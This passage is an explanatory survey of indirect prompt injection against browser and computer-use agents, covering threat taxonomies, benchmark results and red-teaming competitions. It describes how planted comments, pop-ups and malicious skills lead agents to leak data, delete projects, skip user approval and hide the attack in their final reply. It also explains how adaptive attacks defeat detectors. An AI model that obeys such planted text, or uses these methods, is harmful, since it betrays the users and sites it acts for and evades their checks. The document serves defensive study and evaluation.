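Suppose a page on a supplier's site shows its prices, a link to the customer's invoices, and comments from other customers. An attacker can post one plain-text comment there and controls nothing else. (If the site ran code posted in comments, that would be a separate flaw that could affect anyone who opened the page.) A scraper collects the prices and comments. A script logs in and downloads the latest invoice. The user asks an agent in their everyday browser to do the same job as the script and to report anything unusual.

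| | Scraper | Script | Logged-in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does with the comment | Stores it as text | Ignores it | Reads it with the rest of the page |
| Effect on the result | Misleading text in the dataset | Normally none | Possibly a false report to the user |
| Next action | The next page on its list, or a link in the comment if it follows every link | The next programmed step, or an error if the comment disrupts the layout | Possibly an action the attacker wants, such as opening a link |
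| Supplier account | Not logged in | No effect | Possible disclosure or change of account details |
| Other accounts | No access | Normally no access | Possible access to any account open in the browser |
| Main protection | Checks on the data | Fixed steps and a restricted account | A restricted account and checks outside the model |

Each possibility in the last column depends on several things going wrong. The model may ignore the comment, the harness may ask the user to confirm, or the site may require a password before it changes anything.

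Trail of Bits, a security company, divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits and the wider internet. It describes four kinds of unsafe movement between them. Untrusted text can enter the conversation, and so can private data from the user's sites. Material from the conversation can also change the user's browsing, for example by logging the user in to an attacker's account, or be sent to the wider internet.

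To steal the customer's account details, the attacker needs three of these movements. The comment has to enter the conversation, the account details have to enter it too, and the agent has to send those details somewhere the attacker can see. An agent that reads the page while logged out has no account details to leak, but it could still give the user false information, because that takes only the first movement.

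### How researchers classify the risks

Other researchers sort the risks by who starts the attack or where it takes place. *Harness Matters* (2026) separates attacks by malicious users from attacks through websites. Among the website attacks, it considers prompt injection and deceptive page design the main practical risks. Attackers can also make tiny changes to an image or text that cause a model to misread it, but they must tailor them to a particular model. Zverev and colleagues divide website attackers by what they control: a whole site, a post on a site the user trusts, or a frame embedded in a trusted page, such as an advertisement.

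*SAFEFLOW* (2025) has separate categories for web pages, applications and the operating system, so it suits desktop agents better. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the model from attacks on the system around it. The latter include attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop, much like the traps that sites set for scrapers.

The broadest list is in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), by Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft. The paper identifies seven risks that it calls unique to these agents. The table sets each one beside its nearest equivalent in ordinary automation.

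| Risk | What happens to an agent | Nearest equivalent in a script or scraper |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive interfaces | It clicks something that is not what it seems, or that changed after the last screenshot | A script can click the wrong thing after a page changes |
| Running an attacker's code | A series of harmless-looking actions ends with the attacker's code running | A tampered package or browser exploit |
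| Exposed reasoning | The model's working notes reveal private data or plans | Logs can leak data, but contain no reasoning |
| Bypassed approval | It takes a sensitive step without asking the user | None, if the programmer built a compulsory pause into the script |
| Indirect prompt injection | It follows instructions in a page or file | None, unless the program passes text to a model |
| Unclear identity and excessive delegation | Sites can't tell it from the user, and it does more than the user intended | Sites may mistake a script for the user, but its steps are fixed |
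| Harmful content | It repeats false claims or pieces together private facts | A scraper can collect false claims |

Several of the threats to computer-use agents are not unique to them. In one test by Jones and colleagues, a visible button for entering a blog lay exactly over a hidden form that made a simulated payment on another site. When they asked OpenAI's Operator to open the blog and summarise the latest post, its click submitted the payment. OpenAI has since added protections. A person would probably have clicked the same button, and web developers have long known this trick as clickjacking. Using an agent also leaves the record unclear, because the payment site logged the click as an ordinary one by the user.

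Bypassing the user's approval is a threat more specific to agents. Jones and colleagues found that the model itself often decides whether an action is sensitive enough to need the user's consent, so an attacker who misleads the model can also disable this safeguard. In scripted automation, a pause for approval is written into the script and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### Where the distinction breaks down

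Which threat model applies depends more on whether a language model reads text from strangers, and what actions its output can trigger, than on the type of product. Some scripts use a language model for one step, and some agents have less freedom than an ordinary script.

David C's example of an instruction hidden in a CV shows how a fixed program can also face the new risk. The model only scores each CV and can't click anything or choose the next step, but the program acts on the score. The attacker can affect only what the score controls, which here is who gets an interview. If a similar program used a model to approve invoices, an attacker might be able to obtain a payment.

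Restrictions on an agent can remove much of the risk. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system limited to approved procedures, with physical safety locks, may deserve more trust than an apparently less consequential agent with unrestricted network access and credentials. Zverev and colleagues built a browser agent on a similar principle. Its harness hides strangers' text from the model that plans the actions. If that model requests the text, the harness then requires the user's approval for consequential actions. On 28 linked test websites, the agent blocked all 56 attacks with each of five models. The researchers even let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had read untrusted text. The agent completed 67–86% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the model. However, the design relies on website operators to label which parts of their pages come from strangers, and ordinary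 pages don't carry such labels.

A short list of permitted actions is not enough by itself. If the list includes "click", the agent can still do almost anything the site offers. Narrower permissions can also fail. In Hossen's setup scenario, the user had delegated the kind of action the agent took, and the harm came from the address the page supplied. An effective restriction therefore has to cover an action's details, such as the recipient or amount, as well as its type.

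Even a tightly restricted agent can act on false information. *SAFEFLOW* counts forged prices and product details as attacks in their own right, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss them because they contain none. An agent that can only recommend an electricity supplier might still recommend the wrong one because of a forged price. A scraper that collected the same price would also pass on the error.

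## Independent tests of agents against hostile page content

Since late 2024, researchers have published tests of how agents respond to hostile text and images on web pages. Attack success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the models, the attacks and the definitions of success, so a single rate means little without a description of the test.

### How a test works

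An attack on a live website could harm real users, so researchers test agents on copies. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and of a forum like Reddit. Each case pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to add a thumbs-up to a discussion, while the attacker wants it to delete the user's project. Like anyone with an account, the attacker can write posts and comments but can't change the page's layout or other people's posts. The researchers plant the attacker's text and then run the agent.

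A script then checks the state of the site. If the project is gone, the attack succeeded, regardless of what the agent reported. The script also checks for the thumbs-up, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack without being useful.

This check misses agents that try to do what the attacker wants but fail partway. Evtimov and colleagues therefore had another language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and decide whether it had abandoned the user's task. Most later tests also report both an attempt rate, the share of cases in which the agent starts on the attacker's goal, and a completion rate, the share in which it achieves that goal. The attempt rate is a better guide to how easily an agent is misled, and the completion rate to how much damage follows. But a failed attempt can still do harm. If an attacker wants a file uploaded and then deleted, an agent that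 manages only the upload has still leaked the file.

Some agents never reach the page that contains the attack, so *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) started most of its cases with the agent already there. This keeps poor navigation from being mistaken for resistance to attack, but it overstates the risk in ordinary use. In 50 cases chosen because the attacks had worked well, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time when the agent started on the hostile page and 50% of the time when it had to get there itself.

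### Early results: many attempts, few completions

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, a set of copied websites. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The clicks led nowhere, so the figure measures distraction, not theft or damage.

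The attacker in the main test also knew the user's request and worded the pop-up to match it, which a real advertiser could rarely do. When a language model instead guessed the request from the screen, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 54% for GPT-4 Turbo using OSWorld screenshots, and from 62% to 8% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did little to protect them.

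The WASP benchmark has 84 test cases, in which the attacker knows the user's request. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, started on the attacker's goal in 86% of cases and completed it in 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started in 54% and GPT-4o in 43%, but each completed fewer than 4%. A warning about instructions in web pages cut GPT-4o's attempt rate to 23%, but Claude's only to 50%. o1 had the highest attempt rate even though OpenAI had trained it to give text from tools lower priority than the user's instructions.

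Evtimov and colleagues used the term "security through incompetence" for the gap between how often agents attempted an attacker's task and how often they completed it. The agents they tested could complete only 2–21% of a standard set of ordinary tasks on the same two sites, so an attacker who hijacked one could not rely on it to finish a task. The most capable agent, o1, also completed the attacker's tasks most often. If incompetence was the main protection, attacks should succeed more often as agents improve, unless developers also make them harder to mislead.

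### Attacks visible on the screen

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The hostile instructions are visible, appearing in pop-ups on the first three sites and in messages or emails on the other two. A person would usually notice them, but the researchers assume that nobody is watching.

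One study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's computer-use harness, with access to files and a command line. It also tested six models in Browser Use: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Three language models voted on whether each agent had attempted and completed the attack. Their votes matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

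On the three sites with pop-ups, each of the six Browser Use agents attempted at least 94% of the attacks. GPT-5 completed 84–97% of the attacks on those sites and 50% of the attacks sent by email. These rates are far higher than WASP's, even for GPT-4o, which was in both tests. An agent's completion rate therefore depends on the attack and the site as well as on its general ability.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both harnesses. On the Amazon copy, it completed 32% of attacks in Anthropic's harness and 100% in Browser Use, a difference that Cao and colleagues attribute partly to Anthropic's added protections. On Messenger, however, it completed 46% in Anthropic's harness and 17% in Browser Use. The two harnesses also ran different sets of cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness.

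How often an agent attempted an attack also depended on the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but only 17% when the user wanted a summary. Sending information out looks like a normal part of replying. Summary requests can still be unsafe, though. Hossen's agents approved an outside application's access while summarising a page.

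### From a web page to the user's computer

RedTeamCUA connects a virtual desktop from OSWorld to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The user asks for help with a task such as installing software, and the agent looks up how to do it on one of these sites. The page contains planted instructions to leak files, delete data or disable part of the computer. Nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four combinations of wording give 864 cases. Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

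GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 64% and completed 43%. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rates, attempting 14% and completing 7.6%. However, Operator paused when it detected a possible injection or was about to take an important step, and the researchers assumed that the user would then stop the attack. When they simulated a user who approved everything, Operator completed 31%.

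The same research group later ran newer Claude models on the 50 high-risk cases, this time from the start of each task. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases against Claude Opus 4, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model they tested. These figures don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because the researchers had picked the attacks that worked best on earlier agents.

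The researchers also inspected how each case ended, which allows a direct check of the incompetence claim.

| Model | Could not reach the page or finish the attack | Ignored the attack | Recognised the attack | Carried out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 3 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

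Attacks succeeded equally often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but they failed for different reasons. Of the 25 that failed against 3.7 Sonnet, 22 did so because the model couldn't navigate or finish the job. Opus 4.6 had no such trouble, and every failure was because the model identified the attack. Opus 4.5, which came between them, was competent but still rarely recognised an attack, and it was the most dangerous of the four to use. So the claim holds for the early agents, which lost their protection as they improved. Opus 4.6 was protected instead by its ability to spot attacks, which worked half the time on these cases.

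Incompetence also protected agents only against long attacks, so even a weak agent can do serious harm when the harm takes only a step or two. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* reports a rerun of some VPI-Bench pop-ups on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The model attempted 98.8% of the attacks and completed 35.1%. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when the attack required only a file upload, but in only 1 of 108 when it also had to delete or edit a file.

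### Attacks that leave the user's task intact

Most tests measure only harm to the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, also counted harm to sellers and the website. They used a copy of an online shop and put attacks in reviews, ratings and product details, which customers and sellers can normally edit. They ran Browser Use and another browser agent, NanoBrowser, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 42–69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

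Attacks on sellers, such as distorted reviews or malicious cancellations, were the most likely to succeed. Attacks on users succeeded in roughly half of runs and usually left the requested task complete. A shopper who checked only that the right product had been ordered would not notice that the agent had also disclosed an address. Checking the result is therefore of limited use for catching attacks, and testers can't treat a completed task as a sign that the attack failed.

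### Do older attacks work on newer models?

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) wrote imitations of published attacks and tested them on newer models. The test used eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, with 56 attack templates and 24 multi-step tasks. No attack succeeded in 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to 2.6%.

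Most of the study's 793 runs provide little evidence about newer models. In 564 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o did a simple reading task. Attacks succeeded in about 6.5% of these, nearly always by getting the agent to treat its work as finished. Only 158 runs used the two newer models on longer tasks. Saban excluded 18 of them because the correct answer to a banking task had changed, although in two of those 18 the agent had stopped early, as the attacker wanted. Four of the remaining 140 contained no attack, according to the paper's breakdown.

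The range of tasks was also narrow. The 40 runs that imitated attacks from earlier papers used two tasks, requesting leave and answering an email, and GPT-5.4 never finished the email task within its step limit. The 2.6% bound therefore applies only to attacks and tasks much like these, not to the whole web.

Within that range, the resistance seems to come from training. Saban tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four different system prompts, one of which encouraged it to follow notices on the page, and no attack succeeded with any of them. An automated attacker that added random text to the templates and kept whatever worked best also failed in all 100 runs. But it had only five tries at each combination of task and template, and Saban expects attackers trained for longer to do better.

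The same two models did much worse as coding agents. Developers can give such an agent a "skill", a file of instructions for a type of job, and Saban wrote malicious ones that told the agent to leak code or passwords. The most effective method succeeded in all 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another succeeded in 79 of 100 runs with GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that model developers have trained their models mainly against the browser attacks that researchers study most. Another possible explanation is that a skill exists to give instructions, so a model has more reason to obey a skill than a web page. Either way, a low attack success rate in a browser doesn't mean the rate will be low for a desktop agent that also runs code.

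Saban also audited six earlier studies, including the pop-up study, WASP and RedTeamCUA. Saban reported that in four of them, the tested model was no longer available and the researchers had not released their exact attack text, so nobody could fully repeat the result. Saban argues that the high success rates in this literature come largely from attack wording that software had optimised. In one of the audited papers, for example, a trained attacker model succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o.

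That explanation doesn't fit all six studies. WASP and RedTeamCUA used hand-written templates and printed them in their papers, although the audit lists both as unreleased. For WASP, the age of the models is a more likely reason for the gap. RedTeamCUA's hand-written attacks still succeeded in half of the selected cases against Claude Opus 4.6, a model of the same generation as Sonnet 4.6. These attacks targeted a whole computer and looked like part of the instructions the user had sent the agent to find. Either feature could account for the difference.

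In a small rerun of VPI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 started to follow the attack in only 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 with hostile messages and emails. Similar pop-ups had distracted every model tested in 2024. Saban warns against citing the benchmark as evidence that such agents are safe in deployment.

### Attacks that adapt to a defence

The tests so far mostly use attacks fixed in advance, but a real attacker who fails can change the page and try again. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, a November 2026 study from the University of Utah, introduces a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI to measure how much this helps the attacker.

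Each test page shows a pop-up over a screenshot of one of ten real websites. The pop-up looks like an ordinary security check, sign-in notice or permission request, and a screenshot of the page doesn't reveal where the button leads. The attacker wants the agent to download a file, type into a false login form or grant a permission. The researchers count the attack as a compromise only if the agent does one of these things before a defence intervenes. They separately record whether the agent reached the attacker's page and whether it did anything there, which shows where each attack stopped.

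Qwen3-VL-8B was tested both as a screenshot-only agent and as a browser agent with a list of the page's elements. A second copy of the model served as the adaptive attacker. It had access to each defence's workings and responses, and could try up to ten versions of each page. The table gives the compromise rates before and after this process.

| Defence | How it works | Browser agent, before → after | Screenshot agent, before → after |
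|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89% | 92% |
| WARD, two sizes | A model trained to detect hostile pages | 87–89% → 92–95% | 92% → 96% |
| SnapGuard | Checks the screenshot's visual patterns and wording | 16% → 81% | 24% → 78% |
| Three detectors from WAInjectBench | Classify the page's image or text | 89% → 94–96% | 92% → 96–97% |
| DeAction | Compares each action with the user's task | 70% → 74% | 61% → 88% |
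| Warnings from VPI-Bench, WASP and the pop-up study | Tell the agent to distrust page content | 89–94% → 95–97% | 97–99% → 99% |
| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of safe reasoning | 91% → 95% | 37% → 70% |

One of the three WAInjectBench detectors needs page text, so it ran only with the browser agent. Averaged across all the defences, the adapted attacks compromised 92% of runs with each agent.

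Most of that 92% reflects how vulnerable the agent already was. Without any defence, the original pop-ups compromised about nine runs in ten, and most of the defences hardly changed that. Before adaptation, the study's results average 81% for the browser agent and 78% for the screenshot agent, so adaptation added 11 and 14 percentage points. Its effect was largest where a defence had seemed to work. SnapGuard had stopped most of the original attacks, but nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity. That check didn't detect what the attacker wanted, so most of the protection disappeared once the page's look changed.

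WARD's performance depended heavily on which attacks were used to test it. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that their system had nearly perfect detection on unfamiliar tests and good resistance to adaptive attacks. In the Utah tests, it stopped every VPI-Bench pop-up shown to the browser agent. Those pop-ups state the harmful request openly. WARD missed most of AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups, which hide the request, even before the attacker adapted.

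Stronger detection came with frequent false alarms. DeAction raised them in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent. When the researchers retrained WARD on AdaptiveVPI's pages, it blocked all the original attacks but also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot agent and 77% with the browser agent. A user who saw that many warnings would probably start to ignore them.

An attacker may not need access to the agent they want to hijack. Pages that had reliably compromised Qwen3-VL-8B also compromised Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 84–95% of runs, averaged across the defences. The study shows that these defences can't protect a vulnerable agent from a persistent attacker. But these are all small open models. The study didn't test the larger commercial models that Saban found so resistant, so it doesn't show that nine in ten such attacks would work on Claude or GPT. The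 login measure can also overstate the attacker's success, because it counts any text typed into the false form, even if it isn't a password.

### Why the results disagree

The next table compares the tests on three points that affect their results: the model, the attacker's advantages and the definition of success.

| Study | Most recent models tested | What the attacker could do | What counted as success | Success rate |
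|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Match a pop-up to the user's request | A click on the pop-up, counted per step | 86% on average |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 | Write a post matched to the user's request | The attacker's goal achieved on the site | 0–17% |
| Cao and colleagues, VPI-Bench | GPT-5 | Place a visible pop-up, message or email | The attack completed, according to three language models | 0–100%, by model and site |
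| Liao and colleagues, full-length cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Write text matched to a likely request | Harm done to the computer or its data | 50% for Opus 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Edit reviews, ratings and product details | The attacker's goal achieved in the shop | 42–69% |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Use hand-written imitations of older attacks | The agent carried out the planted instruction | 0% on longer tasks |
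| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | Small open models | Revise a pop-up up to ten times | A download request, text in a false login form or a permission granted | 92% on average |

The definition of a successful attack can alone change results greatly. WASP's result for o1 is 86% if attempting the attacker's task counts as success, but 17% if the agent must complete it. The number of tries also matters, and RedTeamCUA's main test counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Weak agents can also make an attack look effective. GPT-4o completed none of Saban's longer tasks, yet an attack that told it to stop still counted as a success.

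Small changes to the test harness can substantially affect the results. In WASP, o1's attempt rate was 86% with its browser tools described in the system message and 58% with the same description in the developer message. The attacker's knowledge of the user's request also mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt rate fell from 50% to 32% when the planted text no longer mentioned that request.

Even a ranking of models may not carry over from one test to another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement was likely, since the benchmarks covered three risks, only one of which was indirect prompt injection. But a buyer can't assume that the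 model with the best score on one benchmark is the safest in general.

How well test results apply to the open web is even less certain. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for attack detectors, warns that real attacks may differ from the ones it contains, so its scores may not predict performance in use. The same applies to every test in the table. None of them included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or the other leading models of late 2026.

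## Developers' own tests and the joint red-teaming competition

Developers test their models before release and publish the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that come with a new model. Because of this timing, the results cover newer models than most academic studies do. But the developer chooses the attacks, the safeguards and which results to publish. A public competition provides a check by applying the same rules to every company's models, and Anthropic now reports how its models handle attacks collected in such a competition.

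### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine companies, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

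The 41 scenarios covered three kinds of agent. In 18, the agent used services such as email or a shop through structured calls. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a web interface from screenshots, for example to moderate posts, manage bookings or approve requests. Participants could write text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an advertisement or a sidebar. They saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

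Unlike earlier tests, this one usually required the attack to stay hidden. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and a marketing email is designed to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A program checked whether the agent marked the message as read. A language model then graded the agent's final reply, and the attack failed if the reply revealed it. Most users read only that reply, so they would probably not notice an attack it didn't mention. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

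Because of this rule, the published success rates are lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate, 8.5%. It took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment rules in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but it met the concealment rules in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the action, so it probably took the action in about 2% of attempts (0.5 / 0.237 ≈ 2.1).

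The rates are also lower because they are calculated over all attempts, including those never submitted for scoring. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted about 68,000 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that used structured calls, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 2.51% on coding agents. But the most and least vulnerable models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, were both more vulnerable in computer use than with structured calls. The rates were 16.2% and 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.1% and 0.6% for Opus 4.5. The computer-use results exclude three models that couldn't read images.

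Even when few attempts succeed, a model can be vulnerable in many scenarios. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37. The published rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

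More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and resistance was so weak that it could be due to chance. A model's family was a better predictor of its resistance. None of the three Claude models had an attack success rate above 1.3%, which Dziemian and colleagues attribute to how developers train their models.

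Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models performed best. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so they could not go easy on Claude. Opus 4.5, the safest model in the competition, nevertheless carried out 83% of the high-risk attacks in Liao and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible because the attacks in those tests had already worked on earlier agents and didn't have to stay hidden, while most attempts in the competition were experiments that failed.

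The competition tested models rather than products, and Gray Swan asked providers to switch off the filters that some of them run by default. It also turned off "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, for ten of the 13 models. It scored each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when Gray Swan later repeated them on the same models.

### Why benchmark scores shift between editions

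Gray Swan kept 2,679 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them against every model. They succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built mostly from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look nearly invulnerable. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

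Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date, so Gray Swan plans a new competition every quarter. Anthropic adopted the resulting benchmark after its models reached or nearly reached the maximum score on an older one. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses an enlarged edition with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Both cards report the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The 2.8% for Fable 5 in the table comes from the chart in the Opus 5 card, as the news site The Decoder reproduced it.

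| | 28-scenario edition | 37-scenario edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, within 15 attempts | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, within 15 attempts | Not tested | 1.0% |
| Best model from another developer, within 15 attempts | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

Between the two cards, the attack success rate rose by a factor of 2.4 for Opus 5 and 2.3 for Fable 5. Opus 5 did not become less secure, and the similar increases are what one would expect if the new attacks were harder to resist. The conditions also changed slightly, because in the later edition Anthropic left on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When one of them triggered, an older model answered instead. This seems to have made little difference, since attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded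 in 0.07% of runs when it answered itself and 0.06% when the older model did.

Anthropic also changed which models it reports. Participants tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models tend to score worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't targets. The first edition included one former target, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that its score was not comparable. The later edition leaves former targets out. As a result, the best score from another developer fell from 16.5% to 9.2% because it came from a different model, and the two figures don't show whether Muse Spark improved.

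Fable 5.1's 1.0% attack success rate is an average across three settings. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used structured calls. The 4.1% figure, about four times the average, is the relevant one for anyone choosing a computer-use agent.

The gap between developers is large. Most of the other companies' models in the later edition had rates of 24–53%. In the earlier one, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The test conditions differed because Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Such safeguards would have helped Anthropic's competitors, so they can't explain its lead. Familiarity with the attacks might explain some of it, because Gray Swan gives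 each partner company the attacks that participants made on that company's models, and the company can train on them. New scenarios in each edition limit this advantage but don't remove it, because attackers reuse their methods.

### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since it launched the Chrome extension in August 2025. The best-known rates are 23.6% at launch, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. Read in order, they suggest that the agent's security worsened sharply in 2026 and then recovered.

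Only the last two figures can be compared fairly, because Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The four figures together don't show a trend. The 1.4% was measured with safeguards and the other three without them, and the two 2025 figures come from earlier tests with different attacks. Anthropic had changed the set of scenarios again, to 110, by the time of the Fable 5.1 card.

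The table shows the results with thinking turned on. The safeguards come from auto mode, which scans what the agent reads and blocks actions that look dangerous.

| Model | Scenarios in the set | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 129 | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
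| Claude Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 129 | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 110 | 6.04% | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 110 | 2.09% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 110 | 0.28% | 2 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 appear twice, and both did better on the smaller set, but on Gray Swan's benchmark Opus 5 did worse in the newer edition. Someone who followed only one of the two tests would conclude that Opus 5 had changed, but whether it seemed better or worse would depend on the test.

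As in the competition, a model's capability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Sonnet 5 resisted these attacks best, though it is smaller and less capable than Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8.

### What ten attempts show

If every attempt against Opus 4.8 had an independent 31.5% chance of success, the probability of breaking a given scenario within ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.315)¹⁰, or about 98%. The attacker would then have broken about 126 of the 129 scenarios, but actually broke 81 (63%).

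Successes were concentrated in some scenarios. Ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios make 1,290 attempts, and 31.5% of those is about 406 successes, an average of about five in every ten attempts at the 81 broken scenarios. An attacker would usually need only one or two tries in those scenarios, but in many of the others might not succeed even after many tries.

By the same calculation, Opus 5's 3.70% amounts to about 48 successes in 11 scenarios, or a little over four in ten attempts in those scenarios. An attack that worked on Opus 5 at all therefore worked nearly as reliably as one that worked on Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did better because far fewer scenarios were open to attack. That benefits most users, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining weaknesses can expect to use it repeatedly.

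The pattern also holds outside the browser test. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% single-attempt rate would imply about 38% within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 20.0%. Extrapolating this way will usually overstate how often a persistent attacker succeeds against a particular target, while the single-attempt rate alone will understate it. Developers need to publish both single-attempt and repeated-attempt rates, because neither can be calculated from the other.

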